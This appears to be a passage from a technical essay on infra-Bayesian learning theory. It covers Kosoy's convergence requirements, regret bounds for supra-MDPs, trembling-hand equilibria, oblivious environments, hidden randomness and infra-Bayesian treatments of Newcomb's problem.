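With γ fixed, the conjecture is false. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) notes that Bayes-optimal agents generally don't become optimal in the long run, and a small example shows why. Action a loses 0.5 in every turn. Action b loses either 0 in every turn or 1 in every turn, and the prior gives the favourable case a weight of 5%. One try would settle the matter, after which the agent could take the better action forever. At γ = 0.9, trying b first has an expected total loss of

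0.95 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.5225,

compared with 0.5 for always taking a. The Bayes-optimal agent never tries b, and a small enough amount of noise doesn't change this. If b is in fact the better action, the agent loses 0.5 per turn forever, although an algorithm that tried b once would have converged immediately.

At γ = 0.99, the expected loss from trying b falls to about 0.48, so the agent tries it. Whatever positive weight the prior gives to the favourable case, an agent will try b if γ is close enough to 1. For a fixed γ, according to the paper on Thompson sampling, an agent can instead become optimal in the long run by adding exploration to a Bayes-optimal policy or by acting optimistically.

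As γ goes to 1, the conjecture holds for any countable class of ordinary bandits that each have a single best action. If every other action does at least g worse per turn than the best one, regret is at least g times the discounted share of turns in which the agent takes those other actions. The regret of the Bayes-optimal policy goes to 0, so this share must go to 0 too.

The same argument does not work for laws in general, because regret does not distinguish π* from π′. Kosoy gave no proof of the conjecture and soon afterwards withdrew the requirement it was about.

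### When several laws are true

Her reason was that a law and its refinement can both be true and share no optimal policy. The example that proved this also shows that a low-regret algorithm can't meet the requirement for the vaguer law. In the example, the vaguer law P is maximal ignorance. Under its refinement Q, action b always yields p and action a always yields q, so a loses 0.9 more per turn. The agent's regret under Q is therefore 0.9 times the discounted share of turns on which it takes a. For this regret to go to 0, the agent has to take b almost all the time. But P is also true, and its robustly optimal policy always takes a.

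A policy can have low regret under both P and Q even though no policy is optimal under both. The policy that takes b until the first q, then a forever, has a regret of 0 under Q and 0.1 · (1 − γ) under P. Both go to 0 as γ goes to 1, so the class that contains P and Q is learnable. In the version with an irreversible first choice, every policy has a regret of at least γ/4 under one of the two laws, so that class is not learnable. Learnability thus depends on whether the agent can correct its choice with little loss.

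Appel and Kosoy observe that an algorithm with low regret on a class of models does about as well as the most favourable guarantee from any true model in the class. In the example, P guarantees a loss of at most 1 and Q guarantees a loss of at most 0.1. When Q is true, a low-regret agent's loss gets close to 0.1 without the agent having to know that Q is true.

The policy that abandons b at the first q is optimal for Q, but it is not robustly optimal. With uniform noise at ε = 0.01, b yields q in 0.5% of turns. After an average of 200 turns, the agent sees a q caused by the noise and switches to a forever. At γ = 0.99 its expected total loss is about 0.40, compared with 0.105 for always taking b, and at γ = 0.9999 it is about 0.98. The learner that compares average losses doesn't have this problem, because a single q hardly changes the average for b. But it occasionally tries a again, so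 it never settles on b completely.

Kosoy then considered the weaker requirement that, if P is true, the algorithm converge to a robustly optimal policy for *some* refinement of P. This avoids the contradiction because the law that allows only the true environment refines every true law. A policy that is robustly optimal for that law therefore satisfies the requirement for every true law.

The weaker requirement does not imply low regret. Always taking b is robustly optimal for Q, which refines P, but its regret under P is 0.1. Kosoy suggested requiring low regret separately, but said she wasn't sure how useful the combination would be. Her own example explains the doubt, because π′ meets both requirements. It has zero regret under maximal ignorance, and it is robustly optimal for the refinement in which taking b right after p yields another p. Every deterministic policy is robustly optimal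 for some refinement of maximal ignorance, so for that law the weaker requirement excludes none of them.

The requirement becomes stricter as laws become more specific. For a fully specified environment, whose only refinement is itself, the requirement is the same as Kosoy's original proposal. But infra-Bayesian agents usually have to rely on broader laws.

### What researchers have proved about regret

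Results about learning unknown zero-sum games also apply to supra-MDPs, where the opponent is Murphy. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang et al., 2020) studies an agent that plays such a game for K episodes of H turns each. The agent sees the states and its own rewards but not the opponent's actions, so it can't learn how the game works even with unlimited data.

They first showed that the usual benchmark, the best fixed policy in hindsight, is too demanding. In their example, the agent makes H yes-or-no choices in a row and gets a high reward only if all of them match a secret code. The opponent scrambles the intermediate states at random, so the agent learns nothing until the end of the episode. It has to search through 2ᴴ possible codes, more than a billion for H = 30, and its regret grows linearly until the number of episodes is of that order.

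Tian and colleagues therefore measured regret against the minimax value of the game, as infra-Bayesians do. Their algorithm's regret is of order K^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, which they believed was the first sublinear bound for unknown games of this kind. The algorithm is efficient, and its bound does not depend on the number of actions the opponent has, which is useful when the opponent represents Murphy and has many actions.

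Appel and Kosoy improved the growth rate of regret to √T, where T is the number of episodes. They treat the choice of a policy for a whole episode as a single decision, and the resulting sequence of states and rewards as a single observation. Before each episode, an estimator predicts the outcome of each policy. The algorithm then chooses a random mixture of policies that keeps regret low under all models that roughly agree with the prediction. It can allow more regret under the other models, because the data will soon reveal whether those models or the prediction are wrong.

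The estimator works like a prediction market. Each model has a bettor, who profits if the model is true and the market's predictions conflict with it. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. No bettor can then keep making a profit, so the predictions can't conflict with a true model for long.

A prediction can agree with a true model and still be too high. Suppose a true model guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 for some action, and the action earns 0.8. A prediction of 0.9 is consistent with the model, but an agent that relied on it would earn less than predicted every time. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the market overestimates rewards. Classical learning theory doesn't need this bettor, because a true model there determines the average reward exactly.

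The regret of this method is at most

2T·d(ε) + α + 2Tδ.

Here α bounds the total overestimation of rewards, and δ is the probability that the estimator fails. The *decision-estimation coefficient* d(ε) measures how much regret per episode the agent may have to accept while it can't distinguish between models within a distance of about ε. The method sets ε to √(β/T), where β bounds the estimator's total error.

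For supra-MDPs with S states, A actions and H turns per episode, a version of d(ε) is at most of order √(HSA)·ε, and β is of order HS² apart from logarithmic factors. The main term is therefore of order

T · √(HSA) · √(HS²/T) = √(H²S³AT).

The bound assumes that Murphy can always hold the expected reward for the rest of an episode to at most 1. To halve the average regret per episode, an agent needs about four times as many episodes under this bound and eight times as many under the bound of Tian and colleagues. But the new bound grows faster with the number of states. If we ignore constants and logarithms and put the rewards on the same scale, it is smaller only when the number of episodes T exceeds S⁷A, which is 20 million for ten states and two actions.

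Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also not computationally efficient. They leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a regret of √T times a polynomial in H, S and A. A polynomial-time algorithm with √T regret exists for players who can see their opponent's actions, but Appel and Kosoy consider that assumption unnatural for their purposes, since an agent sees the outcome but not the distribution Murphy chose.

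None of these bounds excludes foolish optimal policies such as π′, which has no regret under maximal ignorance.

### Converging to a perfect equilibrium

An algorithm can converge to a trembling-hand limit, at least when the game is known. *Last-Iterate Convergence to Trembling-Hand Perfect Equilibria* (Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò, 2022) gives an iterative method that provably converges to an extensive-form perfect equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. "Last-iterate" means that the current strategies converge. With many other learning methods, only the average of all past strategies converges, and the strategies themselves may keep cycling.

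Earlier iterative methods fixed the size of the trembles and approximated an equilibrium of that perturbed game. Bernasconi and colleagues instead follow a sequence of games in which the trembles shrink to zero. They change each game in two ways:

- A minimum probability for every action, as in Selten's definition, makes the players prepare for mistakes.
- An extra term in the payoffs, called regularization, ensures that each game has only one equilibrium, so the algorithm has a definite target.

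The regularization has to vanish faster than the trembles. The example with p and q suggests why. With uniform noise and γ = 0.9, π* is better than π′ by only 0.045ε. A regularization term of that size in the payoffs could determine which of the two policies is chosen, regardless of the noise.

The algorithm only needs to pass through the game tree to make its updates, so it should handle larger games than methods based on linear programming. In tests on small games modelled on poker, Bernasconi and colleagues measured the players' average regret over all decision points, including those that good players never reach. Their algorithm's regret was orders of magnitude lower than that of standard methods such as counterfactual regret minimization, which has been used in programs for large poker games.

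In a game against Murphy, this method would find a policy that prepares for Murphy's mistakes and also for the agent's own mistakes, which Kosoy's definition leaves out. However, it would handle only a single law that the agent already knows and can write out as a finite game. It gives the agent no way to learn which laws are true, and when a law and its refinement are both true, the agent would still have to decide which of the two games to solve.

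## Does the conflict disappear when the environment cannot react to the agent?

Maximal ignorance and its refinement Q, where *b* always yields p and *a* always yields q, share no optimal policy because Q makes the observations depend on the agent's actions. Kosoy therefore considered replacing maximal ignorance with a law that rules out this dependence. Her law, called Λ throughout this section, requires only that the environment be oblivious, meaning that Murphy picks a sequence of observations, or a probability distribution over sequences, that the agent's actions cannot change. As before, q has a loss of 1, *b* has a loss of 0.1, and p and *a* have none.

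### Why always taking *a* wins

In any environment that Λ allows, a policy's expected total loss is

F + 0.1 · B,

where F is the expected discounted share of turns with q, and B is the expected discounted share of turns in which the agent takes *b*. F is the same for every policy, and π*, which always takes *a*, has B = 0. No policy does better than π* in any of these environments, so π* is optimal for Λ and for every refinement of Λ, whatever the discount rate.

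Without noise, π′, which takes *b* right after every p, still ties with it, because the worst sequence for both is again q on every turn.

Adding noise to the observations breaks the tie. Suppose that in each turn, with probability ε, a fair coin toss replaces the observation. For any refinement of Λ, let V be the loss of π* in the noisy environment that is worst for it. Any other policy loses V + 0.1 · B in the same environment. Every finite sequence now has positive probability, so B is positive for any policy that might take *b* after a history in which it has taken only *a*. Such a policy is not optimal at any noise level, so the limit policies take *a* after all of these histories.

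This confirms Kosoy's claim that π* is the only robustly optimal policy for every refinement of Λ, except that the definition again does not specify what the agent would do after its own deviations. The result also holds when the noise is a single draw from a distribution ν, provided ν has full support and is oblivious. An oblivious ν cannot reward taking *b*, whereas it could under maximal ignorance.

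The argument relies on *a* being better than *b* whatever the agent observes. Without such an action, a conflict can return even in oblivious environments. Suppose the agent has to guess each observation in advance and loses 1 when it is wrong. Under Λ, the lowest loss the agent can guarantee is 0.5, by tossing a coin every turn. Under the refinement "p in every turn", the only optimal policy is to guess p every time, for a loss of 0. But an agent that always guesses p in the first turn loses 1 − γ/2 if the sequence starts with q and then follows fair coin tosses. That is 0.55 at γ = 0.9, so no policy is optimal for both laws. The excess over 0.5 is 0.5 · (1 − γ), which shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1 because the agent can change how it guesses after being wrong.

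### What Murphy must not see

If Murphy can choose freely between the states p and q of an ordinary supra-POMDP, he can respond to the agent's actions. The supra-POMDP therefore describes maximal ignorance, not Λ.

Kosoy solves this by adding "Murphy observations", which give Murphy, like the agent, only a partial view of the process. If he sees the past observations but not the actions, his choices can depend only on those observations. The environment is then oblivious, and two states are enough to describe Λ.

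The later theorem in *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* states that every law in the credal-set setting has a supra-POMDP form. It avoids the problem without restricting what Murphy sees, because he makes his only choice before the first action.

Representing Λ in this form requires infinitely many states. If Murphy had a choice that mattered after the first action, he could choose differently after *a* than after *b*, and the environment would no longer be oblivious. So he can choose only the starting state, and each starting state determines a distribution over sequences. With n states, he can produce only mixtures of n distributions, but Λ allows infinitely many sequences.

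Kosoy's theorem about learning communicating supra-POMDPs requires finitely many states, so it does not apply to this description. The noise causes less trouble than it did under maximal ignorance. Every state contains an oblivious environment, so a random slip can only replace one oblivious environment with another, and taking *b* is still a waste.

### Information and commitment in robust POMDPs

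Researchers have worked out how much these details matter for robust POMDPs. The model in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* has observations that only the agent sees, that only nature sees, and that both see. It also specifies who moves first and the *stickiness* of nature's choices, meaning when nature must commit to them.

The paper illustrates stickiness with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, so nature commits at the start (full stickiness). Wind can change at any time, so nature never has to commit (zero stickiness). An intermediate case is a city that tries out several positions for the monitors in its no-fly zones before making them permanent.

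In one of the paper's examples, the agent can guarantee an expected reward of 66⅔ if nature commits at the start, but only 65½ if nature can wait and use what it has observed. The agent's best policy is the same in both cases.

The order of play makes a larger difference. In another example, nature chooses a probability p between 0.1 and 0.9. The guaranteed reward is 150 if nature chooses first and 30 if it sees the agent's action before choosing. The same values would result if one action won a prize of 300 with probability p and the other won it with probability 1 − p. Nature could always reduce the chance of winning to 0.1 if it saw the action, but if it chose first, the agent could win half the time by tossing a coin to pick an action.

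Nature always sees the agent's earlier actions in this model, so its private observations cannot express Λ. We can express Λ with stickiness instead, at least for a fixed number of turns, by giving each turn its own unknown probability of q and making nature fix all of these probabilities at the start, before the agent moves. The paper proves that the game between the agent and nature has an equilibrium for finite problems. The general question is still open for infinite problems with discounting, the kind that infra-Bayesians usually study.

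Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, study the case where nature picks one of finitely many POMDPs and cannot change it later. They label every hidden state with the POMDP nature picked, so nature's only decision is the probability distribution over starting states. The construction for laws similarly includes the environment in the state.

Describing Λ over 30 turns in this way would require more than a billion labels, one for each sequence. But letting nature change its choice during the interaction instead can make the agent far too cautious, which is why Bovy and colleagues reject methods that assume this. In the guessing problem, for example, a nature that could respond to each guess would raise the best guaranteed loss from 0.5 to 1.

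### Coins that Murphy cannot see

Hiding the agent's actions from Murphy makes no difference if the policy is deterministic, because he knows the policy and can work out every action from the observations. For any environment that reacts to a deterministic agent, there is an oblivious environment that produces the same observation sequences with the same probabilities, and so gives the agent the same expected loss. Every deterministic policy therefore has the same worst-case loss under Λ as under maximal ignorance, and the two laws differ only for agents that randomise.

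Randomness also matters for learning. Kosoy was unsure whether a learning algorithm could meet her convergence requirement once laws like Λ were included. She guessed that it could if the agent had randomness that was "dogmatically unobservable" by Murphy, but not otherwise. Here "dogmatically" means that the agent never considers a law under which Murphy can see its coins.

She gave no proof, but her guess is correct for an agent that considers only Q and Λ. To meet the requirement, such an agent must end up taking *b* if Q is true and *a* if the environment is oblivious.

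A deterministic algorithm cannot do both. Suppose it succeeds under Q, so that it takes *b* almost all the time and sees p after every *b* and q after every *a*. Now suppose the same sequence of observations was fixed in advance. The agent sees what it saw under Q, so it again takes *b* almost all the time, although *b* has no effect. At every discount rate, some oblivious environment makes the algorithm behave this way, and a guarantee for Λ has to cover every oblivious environment.

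With hidden coins, the agent can run an experiment in which it chooses between *a* and *b* by a coin toss in each of the first 20 turns. Under Q, the observation matches the action every time. In an oblivious environment, each match has a probability of one half whatever the sequence is, so 20 matches have a probability of less than one in a million. If all 20 match, the agent takes *b* from then on, and otherwise it takes *a*. At γ = 0.9999, the experiment takes up about 0.2% of the total weight. As γ approaches 1, the agent can run a longer experiment for the same share of the weight.

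If Murphy could see the coins before choosing the sequence, he could make all 20 observations match, and the experiment would prove nothing. Even with hidden coins, this solution covers only two laws. It is still unknown whether the requirement can be met for richer classes.

### What hidden coins cost in Newcomb's problem

According to Kosoy, a drawback of hidden randomness is that it "destroys the ability to capture Newcombian scenarios", in which the environment responds to the agent's policy and not just to its actions. In the original scenario, Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

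Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever it contains. But agents who take one box usually leave with $1 million, and agents who take both usually leave with $1,000.

Infra-Bayesians can represent the predictor with the Nirvana trick, discussed in the comments on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*. Murphy decides whether to fill the box. If the agent's action proves the prediction wrong, the agent goes to "Nirvana" and gets a huge reward, say $10 million. To avoid this, Murphy uses his knowledge of the policy to predict correctly. Taking one box then guarantees $1 million and taking both guarantees only $1,000, so the best policy is to take one.

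This representation fails if the agent can decide by a coin toss that Murphy cannot foresee. Any prediction is then wrong half the time, and the agent's expected reward is $5.5 million if the box is full and $5,000,500 if it is empty. Tossing the coin looks about five times as good as taking one box, but only because the representation includes a Nirvana that does not exist in the real problem.

Kosoy added that some Newcombian problems might survive through a more complicated mechanism. An experiment by Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, suggests one possibility. Their predictor reads the probability r with which the agent takes one box, but does not see the result of the random choice. The transparent box contains $1, and the opaque box contains $10 if the predictor expects the agent to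 take only that box. A predictor with accuracy α expects this with probability (2α − 1)r + 1 − α, so the agent's expected reward is

11 − 10α + (20α − 11) · r.

The reward rises with r if α is above 0.55 and falls if it is below.

| Predictor's accuracy | Take both boxes | Take one box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (pure guessing) | $6.00 | $5.00 |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 0.9 | $2.00 | $9.00 |
| 1 | $1.00 | $10.00 |

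Aryal and colleagues had their agent compare a range of values for r, and averaged its results over 1,000 episodes. The agent consistently chose the best policy and earned the corresponding reward. Because it already knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, the experiment tests whether it can plan correctly, not whether a learning algorithm would converge.

The paper's abstract says that the agent outperforms "classical decision theory agents" on this problem. It does outperform agents that follow causal decision theory, which recommends taking both boxes because the choice cannot change what is already inside. But the paper acknowledges that evidential decision theory, which treats the choice as evidence about the prediction, also recommends taking one box here. An agent following it would earn just as much.

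The agent can randomise here without breaking the problem because its model makes the reward depend directly on r. An ordinary environment responds only to the history and the agent's actions, so this model goes beyond the laws used in Kosoy's example. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* also uses more general objects than credal sets to model repeated versions of Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles.

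One of these versions makes both boxes transparent. The predictor fills the second box only if it expects that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the second box full. Murphy can show an empty second box every time, so he never tests what the agent would do with a full one. Trembles address the same difficulty in game theory, and the post also considers a version with a little noise. Kosoy has said she leans towards not expecting agents to succeed in the version without noise.

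### When a dominated action might be right

Kosoy also considered whether an advanced agent should always avoid dominated actions. She suggested that such agents should perhaps be *superrational* even in population games, where many agents interact and each has little influence. Superrational agents assume that others who reason the same way will reach the same decision, so they choose the action that is best if everyone takes it.

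Suppose a million identical agents choose between *a* and *b* every turn, and all of them see p if more than half chose *b*, and q otherwise. A single agent almost never changes the result, so the only effect of its choosing *b* seems to be a loss of 0.1. If one agent ran the coin-tossing experiment while the others kept choosing as usual, it would conclude that the environment was oblivious. But each agent loses 1 per turn if they all take *a*, and only 0.1 if they all take *b*, so superrational agents take *b*. Kosoy thinks that if advanced agents should behave this way, we cannot and should not require them to avoid dominated strategies.

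It is uncertain whether infra-Bayesian agents would be superrational. *Infra-Bayesian Haggling* notes that they do well in most Newcombian problems and considers it natural to expect strong guarantees when several of them interact, "hopefully even superrationality". Kosoy's example does not depend on them being superrational.

### Must the agent sometimes touch the stove?

Because of these possibilities, Kosoy tentatively concludes that an infra-Bayesian agent may sometimes have to touch the hot stove. The benefit it has to keep checking for could have an ordinary cause or come through a Newcombian connection. An agent with a perfect model of its environment would not need to check, but it would also never be pleasantly surprised, so good luck could not lead it to touch the stove.

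Matolcsi gives an example of how much an agent can lose because of such possibilities. The environment is oblivious, but the agent does not know this. Among its observations, it finds a message in Morse code promising a long run of p if it takes *b* until turn 1,000. The promise is false, and a new message then contains an apology and a larger promise for turn 10,000. With a suitable prior, the agent thinks each message is at least 50% likely to be true, because it has no other good explanation for the code. Matolcsi estimates that it keeps taking *b* for about the first 0.18/(1 − γ) turns, which carry 16% of the total weight at any discount rate close to 1.

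Hidden coins would not reveal this trick, because the promised reward is always in the future. Matolcsi calls the prior contrived and suspects that a prior favouring simple hypotheses would avoid the problem, but he has no proof.

Matolcsi also replied to Kosoy that exploration does not explain his original story, in which the agent has already learned about the stove and touches it again only because of unrelated good luck. Occasional checks might add up to 1,000 touches in a million turns, but an agent that touches the stove whenever the weather is good will touch it 500,000 times if the weather is good half the time. Kosoy's argument supports the occasional checks, and might support a few extra ones after a surprise, since unexpected good luck shows that the agent's model is incomplete. But it does not justify touching the stove every time the weather is good, which a bound on regret may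 allow. Matolcsi accepts that the problem may be unavoidable but finds it strange that a change in the weather can cancel the guarantee.
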